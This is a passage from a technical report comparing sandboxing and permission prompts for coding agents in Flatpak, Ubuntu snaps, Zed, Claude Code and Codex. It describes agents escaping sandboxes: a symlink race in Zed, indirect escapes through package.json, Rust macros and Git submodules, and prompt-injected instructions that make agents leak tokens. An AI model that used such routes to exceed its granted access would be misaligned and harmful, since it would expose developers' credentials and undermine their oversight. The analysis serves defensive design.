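Sandbox escapes have continued since the move to file descriptors. Linuxiac's *Flatpak 1.18.6 Patches Two Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a flaw, CVE-2026-133845, in how the Flatpak portal handled file descriptors when it started processes in a new sandbox. The flaw let an application with no special permissions get an unfiltered connection to D-Bus and escape completely. Flatpak fixed it in November 2026. It had already corrected a problem with the portal's descriptors in August, according to Linuxiac's *Flatpak 1.18.2 Released as a Bug-Fix Update* (2026).

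A file descriptor carries access with it, so a service that passes the wrong descriptor to a process also grants the wrong access. Descriptors are still an improvement on paths, because reviewers can list the places where a program hands them over, whereas a path can change to point to a different file at any moment before the program uses it.

### The proposed redesign

Vovk and Wick propose both changes to the present Flatpak and a successor called Flatpak Next.

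The main change to the present system is a service called systemd-appd, which would keep a central record of each application's identity and permissions. When an application connected to the sound server, for example, the server could query systemd-appd for this information and then enforce those permissions itself. Flatpak could place services such as the sound server directly inside the sandbox and stop using proxies to filter messages.

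McVittie (2026), in *xdg-dbus-proxy*, reports that two versions of the proxy let sandboxed applications receive broadcast messages that the filter rules should have blocked. A service is also better placed than a proxy to check a request, because its own code defines what each operation does. But if the checks moved into the services, every service would have to implement them correctly, and a mistake in systemd-appd could affect all of them at once.

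Vovk and Wick also want applications to create their own inner sandboxes with user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets an ordinary program set up a restricted environment without administrator rights. This is the most convincing part of the plan, because a browser that restricts one of its own processes is only reducing access, so no privileged program needs to be involved. The Flatpak portal creates these inner sandboxes today, and three of the four escapes went through it.

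Flatpak Next would break compatibility with existing packages, but users could install it alongside the current version. Its developers would write it in Rust and design it from the start to resist attacks that use paths. Rust alone would not be enough, because its standard library also relies on paths. In his article, Wick sketches a safer interface in which programs pass an opaque handle that contains a file descriptor. The handle would also contain a path, but only for messages and debugging.

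The portals would also get a new design, with no split between frontend and backend, and applications would connect to them directly instead of through D-Bus. Wick considers big changes to the existing Flatpak unworkable because of its accumulated code and the need for backward compatibility. The redesign has no timeline, so for now the portals depend on fixes like the one in April 2026.

### Checking a request for the sibling repository

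In the sample task, the agent asks to read the sibling repository at `../other-project`. A harness that grants this request could become a confused deputy, because the model may have made the request in response to text written by strangers.

Wick's rule against paths cannot apply to the agent's request. The agent has no access to the folder, so it has no descriptor to pass and can only give a name. The harness has to turn that name into a descriptor before it does anything else. The code editor Zed has the same problem.

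The harness should open the folder that contains both repositories and look for `other-project` there, because that folder is normally outside the agent's control. The agent can write to the project folder, and so can the packages that its tests execute. If the agent asked for `reference/other-project` inside the project, a test script could replace `reference` with a link and redirect the lookup at any time.

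It can then make these checks before it grants access:

1. The name leads to a folder below the starting folder, without passing through a link. If the developer uses links deliberately, the harness can resolve them and ask about the real location.
2. The request is no wider than one repository. A request for `..` alone would include every project that the developer keeps there.
3. The question shows the location that the harness found. The agent's own description may be useful as an explanation, but it should not be the only thing on the screen.
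4. The folder that the harness mounts is the one it asked about. It should keep the descriptor while it waits for an answer and then use the same descriptor to make the folder available read-only.
5. Nothing else in the request changes how the harness builds the sandbox. It should apply the agent's environment variables only inside the sandbox, and it should never let the agent's text act as an option to bubblewrap.

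The fourth check matters more when a request has to wait for a person than it does in most portals. The trash portal left only a brief gap between checking a file and moving it, but a developer might take ten minutes to answer a question. During that time, a background process from an earlier command could change any path it can access.

A symbolic link in the sibling repository could also expose the token in the developer's `.npmrc`. A shell command in the sandbox can't follow the link if the sandbox doesn't contain that file, but an agent's built-in tool for reading files may run outside the sandbox. If that tool only compares the text of a path with a list of permitted folders, it could follow the link and read the token. The tool can prevent this by opening files relative to the permitted folder's descriptor and refusing any path that leads outside that folder.

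Most of this work is unnecessary if the developer adds the sibling repository when setting up the job. The harness can then open the folder before any downloaded code has run, and it doesn't have to interpret a name the agent supplies.

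## Ubuntu's prompts at the moment of access

Ubuntu has an alternative to portals that works with unmodified programs such as npm and Git. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, calls it permissions prompting and builds it for Snap packages, or snaps. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel holds the attempt until the user answers a prompt, then allows or refuses it.

### From a system call to a dialog

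A strictly confined snap runs under an AppArmor profile, a list of the files and other resources the snap may use. The background service snapd writes this profile from the interfaces that the packager requests, which are Snap's equivalent of static permissions. The `home` interface covers the non-hidden files in the user's home directory.

Normally AppArmor allows everything in the profile without asking. Calder, in *Permissions Prompting*, explains what changes when the user turns prompting on:

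1. snapd puts the word `prompt` in front of certain allow rules in the profile.
2. A program in the snap tries to open a file that one of these rules covers. AppArmor holds the call and sends a request to snapd.
3. snapd looks for a stored answer that fits. If it finds one, it replies at once and the user sees nothing.
4. If there is no stored answer, snapd notifies the prompting client, a separate program that draws the dialog.
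5. The user allows or denies the request, and chooses which operations the answer covers and how long it lasts. For files, the user also chooses the paths.
6. snapd stores the answer as a rule, unless the user chose "once", and passes the decision to AppArmor. The program's call then succeeds or fails.

One reader hoped prompting would let the text editor gedit open files in `~/.ssh` and `/etc`, which its snap cannot reach. Calder, who works on snapd at Canonical, replied that it would not, because prompting is "a filter, rather than a hole punch". snapd prompts only for access that the snap's interfaces would otherwise allow automatically. With portals, by contrast, an application starts with very little access and gains more each time the user approves a request.

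A filter also fails more safely than a portal. snapd never opens a file on the program's behalf, so it has no access of its own for a caller to misuse. If a bug made it skip a prompt, the snap would get only the access it has on any machine with prompting turned off, whereas the worst portal bugs gave applications access to the whole host.

Snapcraft's *snap-interfaces-requests-control interface* describes the connection that gives a snap access to prompts and rules. snapd does not make this connection automatically, so an ordinary snap cannot approve its own requests.

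### What a rule contains

Each rule applies to one user, one snap and one interface, according to snapd's *prompting* documentation (pkg.go.dev, 2025). A rule for files also has a path pattern and separate answers for reading, writing and executing. The pattern `/home/username/code/project/**`, for example, matches everything in the project folder at any depth.

These operations are broader than their names suggest. In Debian's *constraints.go*, writing includes deleting a file, renaming it and changing its permissions. A developer who lets an agent write to a folder therefore also lets it delete the files in it.

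Each answer can last until the user logs out, for a set time, or forever. A single rule could allow reading forever and writing until logout, while denying execution. If a program requests several operations together, snapd allows them automatically only when the rule allows all of them. It refuses the request if the rule denies any of them. Camera rules have no path and cover every camera.

A rule doesn't record which program inside the snap made the call. If a coding agent were packaged as a snap, its rules would apply to Git, Node and any script from a downloaded package that ran inside it. A developer working on two projects at once would also have one set of rules for both.

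### While the program waits

The program makes a call that normally returns almost immediately, but the calling thread is blocked until the user answers the prompt. The program receives no notice that a prompt is on the screen.

In July 2022, a commenter named smcv gave one reason for Flatpak's static home directory permission in the same LWN discussion about Flatpak. Flatpak could have put a FUSE filesystem between applications and the user's files and asked about each access, but many applications would have frozen while they waited, unable to respond even when the user tried to move or close the window. A portal request avoids this freezing because the program expects the answer to arrive later.

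The objection is strongest for programs that open files on the same thread that draws their window. A compiler has no window to freeze, so a short wait does little harm. For a coding agent, time limits are the bigger risk. Tests often have them, and a harness may stop a command that runs too long. A test could then fail only because the developer was away, and the model might look for a fault in the new library.

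snapd's own code has limits as well. Debian's *export_test.go* refers to two timeouts and a maximum number of outstanding prompts per user. Calder accepts that prompts make little sense on a server where nobody is logged in, and suggests writing the rules in advance. A video transcoder with access to the Videos folder and a rule denying everything else would never raise a prompt. An agent that works overnight could run under rules like these.

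### From 24.10 to 26.04

Prompting began as an idea closer to a portal. An early proposal on the AppArmor mailing list, *prompt qualifier*, would have added a `prompt` rule listing the files a trusted picker could offer. The kernel could not have enforced this rule, and the proposal warned against assuming that the kernel would ever pass questions to a program outside it. By March 2023, a request to change Ubuntu's kernel, *LSM stacking and AppArmor refresh for 6.2 kernel*, included ten prompting patches.

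The feature reached users as an experiment in Ubuntu 24.10. Canonical's *Ubuntu Desktop's 24.10 Dev Cycle* explained that it would stay off by default until the prompts were easier to use. The announcement's demonstration shows the problem. OMG! Ubuntu reported that saving one image from Firefox to the home directory triggered two prompts, because AppArmor checked access to the home folder separately from permission to write the image file.

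Canonical planned better suggested answers and clearer handling of overlapping prompts. It also wanted the client to notice a series of similar prompts and offer further options. Calder lists what has changed since:

| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 24.10 | Prompts for the home directory, with simple and advanced views |
| 25.04 | Rules with the same path pattern merge; each operation can have its own answer and duration; waiting prompts survive a restart of snapd |
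| 25.10 | Camera prompts; answers that last until logout; better default answers; fewer repeated prompts; closer links between prompts and application windows |
| 26.04 LTS | Microphone prompts; redesigned dialogs; improved handling of "Allow once" and "Deny once" |

The dialogs in 24.10 were meant to give as much information as possible about the attempted action, the permission and its duration. The current ones still let users set narrow permissions, such as giving an image editor access to only the PNG files in one subfolder of Pictures. OMG! Ubuntu described the feature in 26.04 as "less naggy" than before.

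It is hard to say how much less, because Calder gives no count of prompts before and after the changes and doesn't say whether saving that image now takes one question or still takes two. Ubuntu collects no telemetry by default, so Canonical relies on users to report their experience, and people who turn on an experimental security feature are probably more patient with prompts than most.

For microphone access, WirePlumber, the program that manages audio streams, checks with snapd whether the snap may record, whereas the other prompts rely on AppArmor to intercept the call. As with a portal, a service outside the sandbox handles the request, but the application still doesn't need any new code.

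Prompting remains experimental and optional in Ubuntu 26.04, and some people who turned it on reported freezes or crashes. In *Screen freezes or kernel panics after enabling permission prompting on 26.04*, astrojuanlu described the whole machine freezing after they downloaded an image in the chat program Mattermost and then showed it in the file manager. Turning prompting off and rebooting solved the problem. Another user got a crash by saving a web page in Firefox on a fresh installation. A reply mentioned a known lockup on kernels from 6.17 onwards when snapd restarts while prompting is on, but astrojuanlu thought the freezes came right after answering a prompt, so the cause may have been different. These reports don't show how common the fault is, but they do show a risk of routing prompts through the kernel, where a bug can stop the whole computer instead of one application.

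Canonical is still developing the Prompting Client and updated its stable version on 21 September 2026 (Snap Store, *Install latest/stable of Prompting Client*). In October, Canonical restarted work on Ubuntu Core Desktop, a version of Ubuntu made entirely of snaps, which it expects to become the default over time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ubuntu Core Desktop returns as Canonical's plan for an immutable default desktop*, lists permission prompting among the project's open problems.

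### Intercepted calls and explicit requests

Canonical's main argument for prompting is that it needs no help from the application's developer, so users can have the same control over programs that don't call portals. Canonical presents prompting as an addition to portals. Files that the user opens through a portal shouldn't raise prompts, because the portal handles the access.

This is a large advantage for developers' tools. A build may start a compiler, a shell and a dozen small utilities, and nobody is going to add portal calls to all of them. With interception, each tool opens files as it always has.

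The dialog also doesn't rely on the program's description of its request. AppArmor supplies the path and the operation, so a model misled by a downloaded file cannot present a request for private documents as a request for "the test configuration". The program can still influence the dialog by choosing when to open a file and how to name the files it creates, but it has much less opportunity to deceive the user than if a model wrote the dialog's title.

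The drawback is that a path and an operation give little information about purpose. smcv argued that portals are easiest to understand when they work at the highest possible level, because they don't have to infer what a program is doing from its low-level actions. The file chooser portal can identify that someone wants to save a picture. AppArmor only detects an attempt to write to a path, which could be saving a picture, creating a temporary file or damaging someone's work.

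In the sample task, for example, the developer might allow the agent only to read the sibling repository. If the agent then runs `git status` there, Git may try to update its index, a file it uses to track changes, and the developer will be asked to allow a write to a repository the agent was only inspecting. The developer can safely refuse, but nothing in the prompt indicates this.

An explicit request also allows for planning, because it can be made before the job starts, cover several needs at once and explain them. An intercepted call concerns only one access, and comes when the program cannot continue without it. Prompting also only filters the access that a snap's interfaces already allow, so it can't grant anything beyond them, however good the reason.

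That last limit makes prompting less useful for some of the applications Canonical designed it for, those that would otherwise need classic confinement, which leaves them unconfined. Calder points out that text editors, compilers and IDEs often use classic confinement because they need files anywhere on the system. A filter on the home directory doesn't give them those files, so the tools that would benefit most from interception often run outside the system that provides it.

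In Canonical's *Accelerating Ubuntu Core Desktop* (2026), Jon Seager, its vice-president of engineering, instead suggests keeping coding agents away from the developer's credentials and private files by running them in Workshop, a tool that creates separate development environments. Workshop is currently a classic snap, but Canonical is working on strict confinement for it. Visual Studio Code is also a classic snap, and Seager hopes to make it run smoothly inside a workshop while Canonical invests in a confined version.

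A separate environment is probably the better starting point for an agent, because most questions about file access are settled before the job begins instead of being left for the developer to answer through prompts as programs run.

### Which needs the prompts would catch

Ubuntu shows prompts only for snaps, so an agent installed through npm would trigger none. If the agent were instead a strictly confined snap that bundled Node, npm and Git and had the `home` and `network` interfaces, prompts would cover two of the seven needs, access to the project files and to the sibling repository.

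| Need | What happens with prompting on |
|---|---|
| Project files | Question, unless a rule covers them |
| Package registry | Allowed without a question |
| Package cache | AppArmor blocks the developer's own `.npm` |
| File with the token | AppArmor blocks the developer's own `.npmrc` |
| Sibling repository | Question, unless a rule covers it |
| Container socket | Blocked, as it is outside the home directory |
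| Push to GitHub | Connection allowed; keys in `~/.ssh` blocked |

The blocked cache is a minor problem because the snap can keep another cache in its private data. The blocked token is more serious because npm needs it and the developer cannot approve access to its file through a prompt. The developer would have to put a token somewhere the snap can read, which again exposes it to everything in the sandbox.

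The number of questions depends almost entirely on how broadly the developer answers. Suppose one test run reads the 60 project files and 2,000 files from installed packages, executes one script and writes one report. If each file and operation raises one question and no rules exist yet, the totals are:

| The developer's answer | First run | Each later run |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once, every time | 2,062 | 2,062 |
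| A permanent rule for each exact file | 2,062 | 0 |
| A permanent rule for the project folder, covering only the requested operation | 3 | 0 |
| A permanent rule for the project folder, covering all three operations | 1 | 0 |

The narrow choices are impractical for a test run because nobody would answer 2,062 prompts. They would also be fragile, because a new version of a library can add files whose names no rule covers. Folder rules avoid this, and according to pkg.go.dev, one such answer can also settle prompts from other programs waiting at the same time.

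The whole job could take two prompts if the developer sets one rule for everything in the project and another for reading the sibling repository. A tired developer might instead allow the entire home directory at the first prompt. That would also open every other project and document outside the hidden folders, which would defeat the purpose of turning prompting on.

snapd accepts rules that the user adds directly, so a developer could answer both questions before starting the agent by choosing the two folders, much as with a file chooser. A prompt during the job would then mean that a program had tried to use a file outside those folders or to write to the sibling repository. Such prompts should be rare enough for the developer to read them, and the real path in the dialog would help them decide whether the access is part of the job.

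## Zed's sandbox and its requests for more access

Zed is a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Like Ubuntu's prompts, its sandbox relies on the operating system to enforce limits on a program. But when Zed's sandbox blocks an access, the command fails without automatically prompting the user. If the agent still needs the access, it has to ask for it explicitly, much as an application calls a portal.

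Zed added the feature in version 1.14.2, dated 5 August 2026, according to its release notes. Zed's sandbox is on by default, whereas users have to turn on Claude Code's.

### What the agent can do without asking

The sandbox applies to two of the agent's tools, the terminal and a tool that fetches web pages. Zed builds it with bubblewrap on Linux and with Apple's Seatbelt on macOS. On Windows it works only inside WSL, Microsoft's Linux environment. Zed's *Sandboxing* gives these defaults for terminal commands:

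- They can read most of the file system.
- They can write to the open project folders and to temporary space. On Linux, `/tmp` starts empty for each command.
- They can read Git's own data, such as the `.git` folder, but not change it.
- They have no network access.
- They cannot open local sockets, including those of the desktop's message bus and the container daemon.

Git's data gets special treatment because it can contain hooks, scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If the agent could write a hook, the developer's next commit would run it outside the sandbox.

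Zed also has rules that match the text of a command, but they are as easy to get around as Claude Code's. As Zed pointed out when it announced the sandbox, a rule against `git` commands doesn't stop a Python script from changing the same files.

Zed's sandbox differs most from Flatpak in what it lets the agent read. A Flatpak application without static permissions sees almost nothing in the home directory, while Zed's agent can read the developer's SSH keys, npm token and other projects. Limiting reads to a short list of folders would break many commands, because builds use compilers, libraries and settings from all over the system. As a result, only the network rule stops the agent from sending those secrets off the machine. Roesner and colleagues made the opposite choice for applications, allowing network access but restricting access to private data.

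### How a request works

Suppose the agent wants to install packages for the sample task:

1. The agent runs `npm install`. The sandbox blocks the connection to the registry, and the command fails.
2. The model proposes the command again, this time with a request for the registry's host and for write access to the package cache. It has to include a reason.
3. Before anything runs, Zed shows the developer the requested access and the reason.
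4. The developer refuses, or allows the request for one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always.
5. Zed starts the command in a new sandbox with the extra access. On Linux and macOS, a proxy limits web traffic to the approved hosts.

The agent can also skip the first step and ask straight away. Its requests can cover:

- connections to named hosts, given as an exact name or a pattern such as `*.npmjs.org`;
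- connections to every host;
- writing to chosen paths;
- writing anywhere outside Git's data;
- leaving the sandbox for one command.

Zed added requests for access to specific paths only shortly before the general release. Until June 2026, according to Zed's release notes, a command that needed to write outside its usual folders had to request access to the whole file system.

Zed saves "always" answers in the developer's settings file as ordinary lists of hosts and paths. The developer can read or remove them, or write them in advance. This is much easier than inspecting the portals' permission store. A padlock icon in the conversation shows the sandbox's current state.

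The proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS, so SSH and other programs that ignore proxy settings may fail even after the developer has approved the right host. In WSL, Zed cannot limit access by host, so it rejects requests for a particular host and the agent has to request access to the whole network.

Git's data stays read-only in Zed's sandbox even if the developer approves writing everywhere else. Zed also has no separate permission for access to a specific local socket. The agent can get either kind of access by asking to run a command without the sandbox, so an agent with a small need may end up making the broadest request possible.

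A user of Cursor, another editor with a sandboxed agent, reported this problem in *Sandbox blocks `uv run` due to .gitignore marker file in uv cache*. Cursor's sandbox blocked the Python tool uv from writing a harmless `.gitignore` file to its cache. The user tried moving the cache and turning it off, but found that only requesting all permissions worked, which defeated the purpose of the sandbox.

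"Always" is a particularly bad answer to a request to leave the sandbox because Zed could save it only in the `allow_unsandboxed` setting, which turns off the sandbox for every terminal command and removes the limits on fetching web pages. A developer who only wanted to stop being asked about one test command would lose protection for everything else.

### Granting the folder that the user saw

A prompt for write access shows a path, and the developer agrees to the folder they believe is there. Zed's developers describe an attack that exploits the difference, using the same kind of race as the Flatpak flaw of April 2026:

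1. A malicious agent can already write to `/foo`. It starts two subagents, which are helpers that work in parallel.
2. The first asks for write access to `/foo/bar`. The developer is likely to agree, since the agent can write to the parent folder anyway.
3. The second replaces `/foo/bar` with a link to `/home/alice`, the developer's home directory.
4. If the replacement comes after the developer's click but before bubblewrap gets the path, bubblewrap makes the home directory writable.
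5. The first subagent adds the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer.

The gap is usually a few hundred microseconds long. However, the agent can keep trying, and there are ways to make the gap longer.

Zed prevents this by pinning the folder with a file descriptor. It also requires an absolute path that contains no links. If someone has swapped the folder in the meantime, Zed doesn't run the command.

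This protection is weaker for folders on a Windows drive. A descriptor in WSL pins the Linux view of the folder, but not necessarily the Windows folder behind it. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this in their tests, but they found no documentation that rules out an exploit, so Zed shows a warning.

Zed also refuses to use a version of bubblewrap that runs with root privileges, because a model can influence the arguments passed to bubblewrap. This is a sensible precaution, since one of the Flatpak escapes worked through those arguments.

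Pinning guarantees only that the access granted matches what the prompt showed. If the developer approves write access to the whole home directory, the agent can add a login key without exploiting a race condition, and Zed notes that the sandbox should not stop this.

### Where the likeness to portals ends

Zed's editor does the job of a portal. It runs outside the sandbox, where it displays the permission request and stores the user's answer, so the agent cannot answer its own request. The operating system then applies the limits to every process the command starts.

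But the agent has more control over the request than a Flatpak application has in a file dialog, because the model decides how much access to ask for, whereas the dialog lets the user decide how much to share by picking the file. Zed advises developers to refuse a request that is too broad and tell the agent to ask for less, which takes another round of conversation, while approving takes one click. Ubuntu's dialogs let users choose which path their answer covers, and Zed's prompt would benefit from the same option for paths and hosts.

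The agent's reason for a request is useful if the agent is honest. A developer can check a reason such as "npm keeps its cache in this folder", and it may remind them that the agent could use a cache inside the project instead. The reason is much less useful if someone has misled the agent. Zed's announcement gives the example of a contributor who changes a project's instructions to make agents upload a secret key. An agent that follows those instructions may give an ordinary reason for contacting the attacker's server.

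When a request names a host or path, the developer can at least compare the reason with the access. A request to leave the sandbox is for everything the developer's account can do, so the developer can judge it only by the reason and the command, and a command like `npm test` doesn't show what the tests will execute.

A Flatpak application can use portals to ask for a file or the camera, but not to run outside its sandbox. Zed allows that request because some developer tools cannot work inside a sandbox, and recommends approving it only in those cases. But leaving the sandbox solves every problem the sandbox can cause, which makes the request an easy choice for a model that keeps getting errors.

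Sandboxed commands may report errors even when no access was blocked. Releasebot's *Zed Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in version 1.27.0 for sandboxed commands that wrongly reported failure under dash, a common Linux shell. A model could easily attribute such a failure to the sandbox and request to run outside it.

Sometimes the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. Zed's documentation warns that the editor may then run the command unprotected and put a warning in its output, which is too late for the user to stop the command. When Brethof AI's *Zed Agent review* tested version 1.24.4 on Linux in October 2026, Zed instead reported the problem and asked before running the command.

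### Files that run outside the sandbox later

Zed's *Tools* describes the agent's other tools, which edit, move and delete files. These tools follow Zed's permission rules, but the operating system does not confine them. It also does not confine the editor's ordinary terminal, MCP servers or language servers (background programs that analyse code as the developer works).

An agent can escape the sandbox indirectly by writing something that one of these programs will run. In a Node project, it could change the test script in `package.json` and wait for the developer to run `npm test` in their own terminal. In a Rust project, it could add a macro (code that generates other code), which the language server would build and run without the developer doing anything.

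The agent can also use Git to get around the sandbox. It cannot change the project's `.git` folder, but it can create a submodule, a repository inside the repository, and control its settings. Some of those settings name programs for Git to run. If the developer's shell prompt displays Git's status, Git may run every time the prompt appears. The agent can also create a new `.git` folder in a writable directory that didn't have one, because on Linux Zed determines what to protect when the sandbox starts.

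Zed recommends reading the changes before committing them, turning off language servers that execute project code, and using a shell prompt that doesn't run programs named by the repository. Reading the changes helps with `package.json` but comes too late for the Rust macro. Brethof AI found that the agent edited files without asking for approval, so the language server could run the macro before the developer had seen it.

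Undoing the agent's edits has also become less convenient. According to Releasebot, Zed removed its checkpoints in November 2026 because saving one before every message slowed the agent down in large repositories. Developers now have to reject the edits or restore files with Git. Restoring a file doesn't undo what a program did while the edited version was in place.

### External agents ask but are not confined

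Developers can also use agents from other companies in Zed through the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for messages between editors and agents. Zed's sandbox doesn't cover these agents, but they can still show permission requests in the editor.

Under Agent Client Protocol's *Tool calls*, an agent asks for permission by sending the editor a title, a list of possible answers and, optionally, an explanation and details of the operation. If the details describe a command, they must include the full command and the folder where it will run. The editor shows the request and sends back the developer's choice. If the developer approves, the agent runs the command itself, with the rights it already had. Agent Client Protocol's *Permission requests* (2026) dates this form of request to July 2026.

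The protocol doesn't require an agent to request permission, and an editor may answer requests automatically if the user's settings allow it. The agent also stores the "always" answers and decides what they cover. Zed doesn't add them to its list of hosts and paths, so a developer who wants to withdraw one has to find out how that agent stores them.

The protocol's advice is good, though. Editors should show commands and paths in full and present the title as text from the agent. Agents should state in the answer how far an "always" extends, and ask again if the command changes or a path leads somewhere new. But the protocol relies on the agent to make this last check and honour the answer, and Zed avoids the need for that trust by pinning the folder an agent asks for.

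This also separates external agents from ordinary Linux programs that use portals. On Wayland, even an unsandboxed program must go through the portal to record the screen, whereas an external agent that can already run shell commands does not similarly need the editor's approval.

Developers who examined the protocol's Python toolkit objected in a GitHub discussion, *Proposal*, that an agent could write a file or open a terminal without requesting permission. They suggested making the request mandatory. That would help when an agent asks the editor to write the file, because the editor could refuse, but it wouldn't stop an agent from writing the file directly.

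The same limit applies to Zed's own buttons. In September 2026 its developers removed the Stop button from terminals that external agents manage because, according to Zed's release notes, the agent controls those terminals and the editor has no local process to stop.

k33g_org (2026), in *Zed Editor + Docker Agent + ACP, but in a sandbox*, solved the problem from outside. The developer had connected Docker's agent to Zed and realised that it was running directly on the machine with access to a shell. They moved the agent into one of Docker's sandboxes, a small virtual machine that can see only the shared project folder, and kept using it from Zed with almost no changes. The protocol carried the conversation, and the virtual machine provided the confinement. For the sample task, the developer would also have to share the sibling repository before starting.

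### The sample task in Zed

With Zed's own agent on Linux, the upgrade job would go like this:

| Need | Default | What the agent has to request |
|---|---|---|
| Project files | Allowed | Nothing |
| Package registry | Blocked | The registry's host |
| Package cache | Read-only | Write access to `~/.npm` |
| File with the token | Readable | Nothing |
| Sibling repository | Readable | Nothing |
| Container socket | Blocked | To run the tests without the sandbox |
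| Push to GitHub | Blocked | To run Git without the sandbox |

The agent can edit the project and only read the sibling repository, as the job requires, without prompting the developer. It can also avoid requesting access to the cache by configuring npm to use a folder in the project.

The token is less safe than it looks in the table. Any process in the sandbox can read it without a permission prompt, so only the network restrictions keep it secret. If the developer approves access to the registry for the whole conversation, the tests can contact the registry too. Even with access to only that host, an attacker's script could leak the token by publishing it in a package under the attacker's own account, because the registry accepts uploads.

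Approving the registry separately for each installation is safer because the tests then run without network access and cannot send the token anywhere directly. They could still copy it into a project file that someone later pushes to GitHub, which is another reason to read the changes first.

The push is hard to do inside the sandbox because the agent cannot change Git's data there. Even if the developer approves `github.com`, the agent cannot create a branch or commit to it. An SSH connection probably wouldn't get through the proxy either. If the developer reviews the changes, then commits and pushes them from Zed's Git panel, the agent doesn't need to ask to leave the sandbox, and a person decides what goes to GitHub.

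The container is the hardest part because, to start it, the agent has to run the tests outside the sandbox, where the new version of the library gets all the developer's rights. The sandbox would then confine the agent's minor commands but not the downloaded code, which most needs confining.

Starting the database beforehand would help in Flatpak but is less effective in Zed's sandbox. Databases generally don't use HTTP, so Zed's proxy couldn't limit the connection to one host. The agent would probably have to request access to the whole network, and the library could then read the token and send it to any server.

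In the earlier example of four installations, ten test runs and one push, the developer would answer 15 sandbox requests if they approved each action separately and each installation asked for the host and cache together. They could reduce this to three by approving each kind of request for the whole conversation, but they would give up the sandbox by doing so. The number might fall to two, because permission to run the tests without the sandbox may also cover the push.

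Zed's separate command approvals add to the total. Brethof AI found that every terminal command waited for the user to click Allow or Deny, so the job's 20 commands, including five that read the sibling repository, could each need another click. The 120 operations on project files need not add any clicks if the agent uses its own tools for them.

A better solution is to have the tests start the database as an ordinary program inside the sandbox. They could connect to it over the sandbox's own loopback interface, without the container socket or access to other machines. If the developer also handles the push, the agent would have to ask only about the four installations, and the new library's tests would run with no network.

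## Command approvals and automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex

Zed's agent asks for access to a host or a folder, whereas Claude Code and Codex usually ask to run a command, so the developer has to read a shell command such as `npm test` and decide whether it should run. Claude Code and Codex can also send that question to a second model.

### What a line of shell text leaves out

The effect of a command depends on things that aren't in its text. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` names, and that script runs the installed libraries. Once the agent in the sample task has upgraded the library, the same command runs different code. `git push origin` sends a branch to whichever server `origin` refers to, and an earlier command may have pointed `origin` at a different server.

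A small detail can change what a deletion command removes. If the variable `DIR` holds a folder's name, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` empties that folder. If `DIR` is empty, the command tries to delete everything on the computer. Anthropic documents a case where the only difference is the type of quotation mark. A `find` command can pass each file it finds to a small deletion script. If the script is in single quotes, it receives the file's name. If it is in double quotes, the outer shell replaces the placeholder for the name with nothing before the script runs, and the command deletes from the root of the file system once for every match.

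Claude Code checks for such deletions before it runs a command, and no stored rule can approve one that it recognises. But like the developer, it has to interpret the command's text. If it can't determine how the shell will parse a command, it may flag the command even if it contains no `rm`. Anthropic warns that the check can also miss commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

### Claude Code's modes and stored rules

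A permission mode sets what Claude Code's agent can do without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six:

- Manual: the agent can read files, but has to ask before most edits, shell commands and network access.
- `acceptEdits`: it can also edit files in the working directory and run common file commands such as `mkdir` and `mv`.
- `plan`: it explores the project and proposes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the developer approves.
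- Auto: a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the developer's place.
- `dontAsk`: Claude Code refuses anything that would otherwise raise a question.
- `bypassPermissions`: almost everything runs unchecked, which Anthropic recommends only in an isolated container or virtual machine.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one paid plan. It became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August, and by late November it was the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Runs without a person present start in Manual mode, where a call that needs approval fails unless a rule or another program approves it.

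The sandbox is a separate setting with two options. Auto-allow runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, while the regular option keeps the prompts. Sandboxed commands have no network access by default. In auto mode, the agent attaches a list of hosts to a command that needs them, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only, so it is narrower than Zed's approval for a whole conversation.

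If a command fails in the sandbox, the agent can by default retry it outside. The retry needs approval, but a stored rule can approve it without a prompt. A strict setting turns these retries off. According to the documentation from May 2026, if the sandbox cannot start at all, for instance because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing, unless the developer has set it to stop.

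Stored rules are lines of text in settings files for a user, a project or an organisation. The allow rule `Bash(npm test)` permits `npm test`, and a deny rule blocks a matching command in every mode. According to *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, an approval for a shell command persists for the project's directory, while an approval for file edits ends with the session. It is odd that the approval for edits expires sooner, since the developer can usually undo an edit.

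When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends broad rules such as `Bash(python*)`, which would let almost any code skip the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as Anthropic's example `Bash(npm test)`, but a test run can still execute any code. Because matching rules take effect before the classifier, a developer who once clicked "don't ask again" for the tests may have exempted a newly downloaded library from review.

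### Codex's sandbox and approval policies

Codex runs in a sandbox by default and mostly asks for approval when an action would go beyond it. The sandbox mode can be read-only, `workspace-write` or full access. A separate approval policy controls when Codex stops to ask. OpenAI lists three common policies: under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set; under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox; and under `never`, it doesn't ask.

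OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version) recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for folders under version control. Commands can write to the workspace and temporary directories, but they cannot change `.git` and have no network access. On Linux, bubblewrap and seccomp, a kernel filter for system calls, enforce these limits. A command that needs more access requires an escalation request, and it can run outside the sandbox if the developer approves.

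Lasting exceptions go in `config.toml` or separate `.rules` files. A prefix rule specifies the first words of a command, such as `["cargo", "test"]`. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise prefixes like this one over `["python"]`, because broad rules remove the boundary they are meant to make easier to work with. But `cargo test` runs whatever code a Rust project's tests contain, so this prefix has the same weakness as `Bash(npm test)`.

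*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

### How often people say yes

In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal testing. This figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

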